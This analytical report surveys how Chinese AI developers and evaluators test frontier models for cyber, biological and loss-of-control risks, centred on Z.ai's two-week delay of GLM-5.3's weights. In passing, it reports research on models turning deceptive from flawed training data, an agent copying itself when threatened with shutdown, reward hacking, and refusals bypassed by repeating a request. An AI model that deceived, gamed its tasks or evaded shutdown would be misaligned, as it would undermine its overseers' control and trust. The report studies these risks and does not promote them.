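On 14 August 2026, ten weeks after the Index's cut-off date, Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

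Z.ai said the reason was the model's skill at hacking. It had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI. Only the later stages of training differed. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this training.

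Z.ai can't have been entirely surprised by the model's hacking ability, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted a model that was better at discovering flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

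Z.ai's own scores support that explanation. The company compared the model with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude that lacks the usual cyber safeguards and that only vetted organisations can use.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find security flaws in software and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
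| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Develop attacks in 869 tasks, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was only moderately better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but more than twice as good at turning them into attacks. That difference matters because defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, so skill at finding flaws helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Defenders also write working attacks to check how serious a flaw is, but a criminal needs a working attack to do any damage.

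The card describes the methods in enough detail for another laboratory to try to repeat the tests. Z.ai ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for AI agents, and limited the model to a few websites to prevent cheating. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, notes that Z.ai adjusted ExploitGym's six hours for the speed at which each model produces text, so they are not six hours of real time. According to Baptista and Chen, nobody had independently verified the results at launch.

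These scores count as published results of catastrophic-risk tests, because such testing covers large cyberattacks. They were also good advertising, since security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws, and the card presents cyber capability as one of the model's two main improvements, next to coding. Few legitimate customers would choose a chatbot for its skill with dangerous pathogens, so a developer has no similar commercial reason to publish a high biological score. The card contains no results on biological or chemical weapons or on loss of control. The cyber scores are therefore weak evidence that Z.ai felt pressure to prove that it tests for danger.

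### What happened during the two weeks

At first, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and six security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It reports that their "intensive red-teaming trials" of the model uncovered 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS.

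The article is as enthusiastic as a press release, and it uses "red-teaming" in an unusual way. According to the article, the partners used the model to attack software rather than attacking the model itself. They found enough vulnerabilities to confirm that GLM-5.3 was good at finding flaws, but their count doesn't measure how well anyone had tested the safeguards.

The partners' work shows how delaying a model's release could help defenders. If they have a powerful model first, they can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can download it. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is a short head start, because security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it.

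The delay also applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by late August, customers could buy access through Z.ai's subscriptions and its API. Selling access before releasing the weights is sensible for a cautious developer, because it can monitor how customers use the model on its own servers and cut off anyone who misuses it. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

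The weights came out on schedule or slightly early. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, dates Z.ai's announcement to the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the launch. noze dates the files to 25 August, so Z.ai may have made the weights available for download three days before announcing them.

Z.ai said in its Chinese announcement that it had added two weeks of comprehensive *anquan* evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. Given that reason, the evaluation probably included cyber risks, although "comprehensive *anquan* evaluation" on its own could also describe a test for forbidden content.

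The model card does not report what the evaluation found. It omits how often GLM-5.3 refused malicious requests, how easily testers got round the refusals and what Z.ai changed as a result. Its cyber scores are those Z.ai had already published at launch, and the technical report it refers readers to is a paper on GLM-5, an earlier model. Z.ai may have given its partners more information. A refusal rate or a short list of the risks covered would not have helped attackers much, though some other details would be useful to them.

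It is also unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the approximate date before it had finished the assessments, and neither its card nor the press coverage of the launch includes a level of danger at which it would have kept the weights private. The company could still have postponed the release if it had found something alarming, but we can't tell whether it was prepared to do so from the fact that it tested for a fixed period and released on time.

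### What the safeguards could still do after release

Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and users can undo it. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reported.

The refusals may not have been strong to begin with. The security research firm Irregular tested the released model and found that it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

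Z.ai's new licence for the larger model is close to the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but adds a condition for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model as a service, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause may help Z.ai's business more than public safety, because it would affect the largest cloud companies, which compete with Z.ai for customers, but not a small group of hackers, who would ignore a licence anyway.

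Z.ai gave less protection to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters to GLM-5.3's 753 billion. While the larger model's weights were still private, Z.ai confirmed that a popular anonymous model called Ox Alpha was Flash, and it released Flash's weights the same week under a plain MIT licence. The release must have come some days after GLM-5.3 launched, because noze found no weights newer than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's Hugging Face page on 18 August. By 2 September Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the larger model. Flash may be worse at hacking because it is smaller, but Z.ai would have had to test it to know. The card for GLM-5.3 gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it does not explain why only the larger model needed a delay.

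Anthropic restricted Mythos much more tightly, keeping the weights private and setting no date for general access. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Z.ai did not extend the delay.

The GLM-5.3 release is still the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a dangerous ability. Z.ai measured the ability, published the scores and temporarily held back the weights. The change covered only one kind of risk. Two months earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with no known safety delay.

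### The other developers

**Moonshot.** When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it too had only promised to release the weights, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights is not in itself a safety measure, and Wagner's remark a month later implies that Moonshot had not publicly given safety as a reason for the wait. Moonshot later released the weights: Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists K3 with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 among models whose open distribution Chinese officials evidently did not regard as an unacceptable risk.

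Moonshot has since become more cautious about hacking. Concordia AI's brief of 29 October reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Moonshot probably had some evidence that Kimi could help with hacking, since a company would be unlikely to restrict an ability it thought its model lacked. That evidence may have come from outside the company, because Z.ai had published a CyberGym score of 80% for K3 and government institutes had also examined the model. A restriction on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

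DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 discusses safety mainly in terms of harmful answers. The company acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into giving practical plans for making explosives, and that retraining could weaken the public model's protections. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate system checked the conversations. None of these results measures how much R1 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

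If DeepSeek did run the internal evaluations that an anonymous source described to the *South China Morning Post*, it received an F partly because it did not disclose them, since the Index's reviewers could not credit work they could not see.

DeepSeek's later models also raise the question that led Z.ai to delay. According to Z.ai's card, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, about one point below GLM-5.3. If skill at finding flaws were enough to justify a delay, DeepSeek had almost as much reason to delay as Z.ai did. The score would be less worrying if V4 Pro was much worse at turning flaws into attacks.

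Concordia AI's brief of 15 October covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce "reward hacking" by AI agents, in which an agent breaks the rules of a task to earn a better score. This work is somewhat relevant to loss of control, since a model that cheats during training is harder to direct. But developers also have a commercial reason to stop reward hacking, because customers have little use for an agent that only appears to have finished a job.

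**Alibaba.** The Index credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' "misalignment propensity", their tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. This tendency is relevant to loss of control, so Alibaba had published something about a catastrophic risk despite its F in risk assessment. The institute also noted that both the Qwen team and a separate Alibaba security team work on safety. The security team could act as a check on the Qwen team if it has the power to delay a release.

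The published details of ByteDance's reorganisation have little to do with catastrophic risks. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level department led by Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported tasks are to find, generate and clean training data, set standards and evaluate quality. It could remove material on weapons from the training data, as TC260's framework recommends, but TechNode does not list this among its tasks.

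Webull, an investment platform, also carried a report that Seed, ByteDance's model-building division, had appointed a separate leader for AI security. This is weak evidence, and a new post or department shows at most that a company has made someone responsible for safety. It matters more what that person tests and whether they can stop a launch.

**Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu.** Tencent's Xuanwu Lab tested GLM-5.3, another developer's model. This shows that Tencent employs people who can examine a model's cyber abilities, but not that they do so for Tencent's own models. MiniMax and Baidu signed pledges, but these do not show what either company tests.

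In the table below, "unclear" means neither the Index nor the press accounts settle the matter. Entries marked "none known" rely largely on Wagner's August 2026 remark.

| Developer | Catastrophic risks tested | Results published | Release changed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Cyberattacks; others unclear | Cyber scores and methods, but no findings from the two-week evaluation on the model card | Yes, GLM-5.3's weights held back for about two weeks |
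| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Cyber offence curbed by October 2026; no known delay of weights for safety |
| DeepSeek | "Frontier risks", according to one anonymous source | Harmful answers from R1; none known from the internal tests | None known |
| Alibaba | Misalignment | Some, according to the Index | None known |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Tencent | Unclear for its own models | Unclear | None known |
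| MiniMax | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Baidu | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

The many unclear entries are gaps in the evidence and should not count as failures to test, but they limit what anyone can claim about Chinese developers as a group. Generalising from Z.ai would probably be too generous to the others, since Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Index's survey and the institute called it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

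### The reasons companies gave

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3's cyber capability as the reason for the delay and did not present it as a response to China's diplomacy. Its model card does not mention the Initiative, the Declaration or the Action Plan, and neither do the accounts of its announcements by Baptista and Chen, Axios and IT之家. TechNode's report on ByteDance's new department does not connect the department with the statements either. The Index describes Chinese companies as deferring to government guidance, but this is the institute's judgement and concerns domestic regulation.

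Z.ai's Chinese-language announcement is modest evidence against the idea that it delayed the weights to please the leadership. According to IT之家, Z.ai explained the extra evaluation without mentioning Xi, who had called for measures against misuse and loss of control only six weeks before the weights came out. This omission is more telling than the one in its announcement on X, because a company seeking the state's favour might well quote Xi to readers at home but would have little reason to quote him to American programmers. It is much weaker evidence about private pressure, which neither side would be likely to publicise. The commerce ministry had met Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

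Z.ai promised in its English announcement to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". Baptista and Chen said this echoed the language of Project Glasswing, under which Z.ai's American competitor Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The AIIA commitments had similarly taken much of their content from the Seoul text. In both cases, Chinese organisations borrowed language about responsible behaviour from foreign documents on frontier AI, which are more specific than China's own statements.

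Z.ai's announcement overlapped with China's diplomacy on access to AI, but not on testing. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control them. The Initiative similarly opposes technological monopolies, and the later statements support open-source development. Z.ai could have made this argument without diplomatic influence, because it makes open-weight models and gains when customers distrust closed ones.

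## What institutes and outside evaluators found

Outsiders have run many of the tests that show what Chinese models can do with pathogens, poisons and malware. Open-weight models are easy to test because evaluators can download them without asking the developer. These tests can't show what the developer checked before release, but a very bad result means the developer either never ran a similar test or ran one and released the model anyway.

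### The Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed member of CnAISDA, wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks. The framework sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with monitoring. Crossing a "yellow line", an early warning, means the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. Crossing a "red line" means the developer should suspend development or deployment.

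*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Lab, applied the laboratory's framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the rest came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. The researchers ran most of the open-weight models on their own computers and reached the others through online services, so the developers did not need to take part.

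No model crossed a red line, but the researchers wrote that existing cyberattack benchmarks were too limited and unrealistic to judge that red line properly, and that experts should make the final decision. They set numerical thresholds for the yellow lines. In the harder of the two cyber tests, a model would cross the yellow line by scoring above 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 41.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.3% and most of the Qwen models scored zero. No model completed an attack that required breaking into one network and using it to enter a second.

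The biological results were more worrying. In one test, BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Human experts found 38.4% of the mistakes, OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 found only 20.9%. On a multiple-choice test of similar skills, R1 scored 76.9%, just below the experts' 79%. The two results show that conclusions about a model can depend heavily on the format of the questions.

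For dangerous biological knowledge, the laboratory combined four results into a safety score. Two measure what the model knows, and count against it. The other two measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, and count in its favour. For R1 the calculation is:

- It answered 86.3% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, which leaves 13.7 points for safety.
- It predicted correctly whether proteins were toxic in 88.4% of cases, which leaves 11.6 points.
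- It refused 84.5% of openly dangerous questions.
- It refused 50.4% of subtler dangerous requests.

R1's scores of 13.7, 11.6, 84.5 and 50.4 average about 40, which is below the yellow line of 55. Lower scores are worse. The table gives the same calculation for other models, using the laboratory's published results.

| Model | Hazardous biology, correct | Toxic proteins, correct | Open requests refused | Subtle requests refused | Safety score |
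|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | 60.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 84.4% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 12.8% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 86.3% | 88.4% | 84.5% | 50.4% | 40 |
| Qwen-3-32b, reasoning on | 83.4% | 86.4% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 21 |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 91.0% | 100% | 74.8% | 49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.0% | 72.2% | 93.6% | 87.7% | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 71.6% | 48.0% | 100% | 74.0% | 64 |

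All eight Chinese models score below the line, as do most of the others. A small Meta model has the best score in the table, partly because it knows less. R1's score would drop from 40 to about 6 if it refused nothing, and users can remove refusals from an open-weight model like R1. A single score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refuses to share it.

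The laboratory said it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and that a firmer claim would need more detailed study. The expert baseline for hazardous biology comes from only two people, and even a small Qwen model beat it, so the test no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. The researchers had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test. They also made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so the models may look safer than they are. However, they cited earlier studies in which models did well on hazardous-knowledge tests but gave people no significant advantage over using the internet.

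The chemistry results need similar caution. On one set of harmful chemistry questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3% and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 4.2% and GPT-4o 10.4%. Models from nearly every developer did badly on this set, so the questions may be part of the problem. Qwen-2.5-72b refused 53.8% of a second set.

The low refusal rates in biology are easier to interpret, because Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini refused the same questions far more often. DeepSeek-V3 answered most of the subtler biological requests, which also shows how little China's content rules do about weapons risks. The criticism is more credible because it came from a state-backed laboratory, which had no obvious reason to make leading Chinese models look bad.

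The laboratory tested models until 10 July 2025, 16 days before the Action Plan came out. The published Action Plan therefore can't have prompted the tests, although the laboratory's staff may have known what the government was preparing.

### Version 1.5 and the models it added

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the report to version 1.5 in February 2026. It reports tests of 13 newer models, eight of them from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Together, the two reports cover every main Chinese developer except Baidu. This matters because it is unclear whether most of these companies test for catastrophic risks themselves.

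The update covers five risks: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It expanded the harder cyber test to 32 simulated environments and added a scenario in which an agent might copy itself when repeatedly threatened with shutdown. In the experiments on deception, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects if as little as 1–5% of its additional training data was flawed. They also tested remedies and found that simply reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection when the agents had picked up bad habits from their own earlier work.

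Liu and colleagues did not update the biological and chemical tests, which is unfortunate because the laboratory had found some of its clearest warning signs in those tests in 2025. As a result, the two reports contain no biological results for Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance or Zhipu.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

One-off reports go out of date quickly because developers release new models every few months. Concordia AI therefore built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests. Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers in China and abroad.

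Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area, and the platform combines them into a risk index. A model counts as riskier if it is more capable or has weaker safeguards. In a simplified version, which is not Concordia's own formula, the index would be the capability score multiplied by 100% minus the safety score. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 50% would then have an index of 20. If its successor had a capability of 70 and a safety score of 65%, the index would rise to 24.5. That is an increase of more than a fifth despite better safeguards, so a higher index doesn't prove that a company has become careless.

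Concordia AI's summary of the first edition, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index on record rose over the year by 31% for cyber, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then less risky in cyber, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable but remained low-risk throughout because their safeguards were stronger.

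Safeguards were weak in most other areas. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the subtler biological requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The platform uses honesty as an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test. But honesty is a very indirect measure of that risk, since a perfectly honest model could still act on its own in ways nobody wanted.

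In May 2026, Concordia AI announced the first-quarter results under the headline that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 may have changed the tests or the way scores are calculated, so the increase is harder to interpret than one between two editions that measured risk in the same way.

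Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab both found high biological knowledge and poor refusals, but Concordia's results are not fully independent confirmation of the laboratory's. Concordia co-wrote the laboratory's framework, and the two use several of the same tests, including BioLP-Bench and the set of subtler biological requests. If those tests are misleading, both sets of results will be wrong in the same direction.

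Concordia also works with the industry it evaluates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai, whose GLM models fall within Concordia's field of work. Concordia also publishes some of the most detailed English-language reporting on AI safety in China, and foreign readers rely heavily on it. Because it helps write the standards, advises a developer and reports on progress, it has some interest in finding that progress has been made. None of this shows that it has been lenient, and its finding about Tencent was unfavourable. Outsiders can guard against bias by rerunning its tests, since most of the benchmarks it names are public.

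The collaboration may also be an encouraging sign about Z.ai, which had no published safety framework in June 2026. Three of its staff have now helped write one for open-weight models, although their involvement does not commit the company to following it.

### CAICT's voluntary assessments

CAICT, the industry ministry's academy, instead tests companies that apply. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. AIIA helps CAICT recruit companies. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, six months after the Initiative and three months before the Declaration.

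CAICT's most detailed results concern models that write code. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 such models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. With 11 of the 15 rated medium or high, CAICT was clearly willing to give the industry poor ratings. A coding model that readily writes malware could help with a large cyberattack, so these assessments come closer to catastrophic-risk testing than most of CAICT's work.

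Other findings show how broadly the word *anquan* is used. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of "content security risk". CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's output of harmful content rose 200% when testers tried to manipulate it, though that content was not necessarily advice on weapons.

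Ding picked out several tests from the 2026 programme, covering coding models, smartphones, development platforms, AI agents used for security, and how much coding an AI can do by itself. None of these examples covers help with biological or chemical weapons, though the last might be relevant to loss of control.

ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results. Companies are probably more willing to take part if a bad score won't appear next to their name, but customers then can't use the results to choose a safer product, and critics can't ask a particular company to explain its score. Registration is also voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay away. Good certificates might therefore show that Chinese models are safe, or only that the developers of unsafe ones did not apply.

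### Tests by foreign governments

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran cyber tests on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with American models whose weights are private. AISI ran the models without using the developers' services, so it did not need the companies' cooperation.

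AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need an expert with ten years' experience. The other was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. In one network, the attacker had to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

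GLM-5.2 did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It got about as far on the long attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the long attack. Open-weight models had trailed closed models by six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare before an ability found only in closely guarded models becomes available to anyone.

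Safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when AISI asked again. A full attempt at a simulated attack also cost less with the Chinese models, at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus. A criminal could make some 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for V4-Pro's weaker skills.

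The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real, well-protected company would be a harder target. AISI warned against drawing conclusions from these tests about other dangers, such as biological ones. It probably underestimated the models' abilities slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

The US government's centre for evaluating AI, CAISI, used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be level with those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. On ExploitBench, a cyber test that Z.ai also used, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's run and 24.4% in Z.ai's own. This is a rare outside check on a Chinese company's cyber figures, and they hold up fairly well, since differences in set-up could easily explain the gap.

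CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards uneven. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly described a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten technical attack-development tasks that did not describe one. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested but much more often than American ones.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This finding is harsher than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's technical ones.

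Foreign evaluators choose what to test for their own reasons. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones on behalf of the US government. The think tank CNAS, which published a report on Chinese AI in June 2026, writes with American national security in mind. They may give more attention to Chinese weaknesses than to equally poor safeguards elsewhere. Their figures are still useful, particularly where a British and an American institute agree in separate tests. Anyone can also download GLM-5.2 to check them.

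### Who can demand a test before release

Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, has argued that China is developing a distributed evaluation system, in which several institutes share the work and no single agency runs it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of frontier-risk tests, which the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance developed with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

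Triolo added that the Shanghai AI Lab has no evident power to demand access to models before release. The lab tested models that people were already using, and for open-weight models, a warning after release comes too late to prevent downloads. Developers are supposed to suspend work if a model crosses the lab's red line, but no rule requires them to.

China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. In an interview described by ChinAI, she said the rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

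A distributed system has advantages. Institutes can try different methods, and a company can't escape criticism by winning over a single regulator. The existing institutes could also take on official duties quickly if the government required tests, because they already have test questions, software and some results for comparison. There is some interest in shared testing both in China and abroad. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described proposals from the World Internet Conference for shared evaluation tools and testing platforms that could support cross-border warnings. For now, the institutes have no power to delay a launch, though they can embarrass the developer.

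### Did safeguards improve after the statements?

Some evidence suggests improvement. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became less risky in three areas during the year to autumn 2025, and Concordia found better safeguards against misuse in early 2026. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was less likely than earlier Chinese models to answer sensitive biological questions. But AISI and SaferAI met almost no resistance from GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, and progress on loss-of-control risks seems to have stalled.

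These results can't show whether the Initiative made a difference, because none of these evaluators published comparable tests from before October 2023. Concordia's platform began about two years later. Concordia launched version 2.0 two days after Xi's speech in July 2026, so those results can't reflect any response to the speech. Only the Action Plan has useful measurements from both before and after it.

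Safeguards also change a great deal without a diplomatic event. DeepSeek-V3, from March 2025, refused 12.8% of the subtler biological requests, while the version of R1 from late May refused 50.4%. China issued none of its three statements between those releases. A single model's settings can matter as much. Qwen-3-32b refused 79.1% of openly dangerous biological questions with its reasoning mode off and only 35.7% with it on. An evaluator who tested one mode before the Action Plan and the other afterwards might have mistaken the difference for an effect of the plan.

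A before-and-after comparison needs a second group that the statements were unlikely to affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models refused 30% of dangerous requests before the Action Plan and 50% a year later, while American models improved from 60% to 78% over the same year. Most of the Chinese improvement then probably came from something that affected developers everywhere, such as better training methods. The remaining two points could be due to chance, or to low scores being easier to improve.

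The Initiative called for developers to keep AI under human control, and none of the three statements mentions biological weapons. If the statements had been driving progress, we might expect to see it first in preventing loss of control. In early 2026, however, Concordia reported better protection against misuse and no progress on loss of control. This is only modest evidence against an effect, because Concordia's headline finding covers developers in several countries, loss of control is harder to fix, and the statements do express general concern about misuse.

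Evaluators could get better evidence from existing models. Open-weight models from 2023 are still available to download, so an institute could ask Chinese and foreign models from before and after each statement the same questions under the same settings. This would keep the test constant and supply the missing measurements from before the Initiative. If refusals rose suddenly in Chinese models after a statement but not in foreign ones, researchers would have good reason to ask the Chinese companies what had changed.

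## Competing explanations for the change in company behaviour

Chinese companies appear to publish more about safety than they did two years ago. When Concordia AI reviewed 2024, it found little public information on what companies did internally. Its July 2026 report examined ten major companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of American host Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Those five did not publish evaluations for every release, and Labenz does not specify how many of the evaluations covered weapons or loss of control. In August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, and by October Moonshot was limiting Kimi's help with hacking. China's international positioning may have contributed to these changes, but several other developments in the same years may have as well.

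### What the witnesses could observe

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the conference in July. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's China centre, met unnamed laboratory leaders and contacts close to the regulators. He concluded that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Regulators concentrated on information security and political content and paid much less attention to weapons misuse. Loss of control hardly figured among the laboratories' priorities.

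If he is right, diplomacy can change testing mainly through regulators, because a laboratory that does only what the rules require has no reason to act on the Action Plan until the CAC or TC260 turns it into a requirement.

These admissions are fairly credible because they did not benefit the speakers. A laboratory leader who wanted to impress an American visitor would more naturally claim to worry about pathogens. Graylin's contacts also claimed that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power cut corners, and they had an obvious interest in saying so. Visitors writing for Lawfare, an American site on law and security, heard complaints about computing power from nearly every AI researcher they met in China. The complaint is therefore common, but that doesn't show that companies would use extra chips for safety tests.

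At one large technology company, however, the general counsel, head of AI security and other senior staff insisted to Labenz that they cared about biological, chemical and nuclear risks. They also told him that they had an AI agent that read American debates on AI safety and reported to them every day. Such a statement is easy to make to foreign guests, so it deserves less weight than an admission. But both accounts could be true, because Labenz also got the impression that large, established companies do more safety work than the start-ups racing to catch up.

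Published documents support the main point made by Graylin's contacts. AI Safety in China described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. HRIC (2026), a China-focused human rights group, cited research showing that officials have increasingly written political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI.

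Anonymity helps people speak frankly, but it also prevents anyone from checking what they said. Graylin does not report how many people he spoke to, and those who agree to meet a foreign visitor may be unusually interested in cooperation. Labenz withheld names although nobody asked him to. He disclosed that he paid for his own trip, but Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese companies, sponsors his podcast. Both men visited the same conference in the same month, so they may have heard from the same people.

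Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open weights, while news agencies were reporting that officials wanted to restrict foreign access to the best models. Graylin offered three explanations: the laboratories did not know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move away from open weights. The third explanation best fits the draft export controls of October, since other open-source exports might get automatic licences. The leaders were therefore probably being honest, but anyone who relied on their statement would have missed an important policy.

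The other sources are analysts who commented publicly in DigiChina's discussion of Xi's speech. They study official texts, so they can see what leaders emphasise but know much less about what a company tests.

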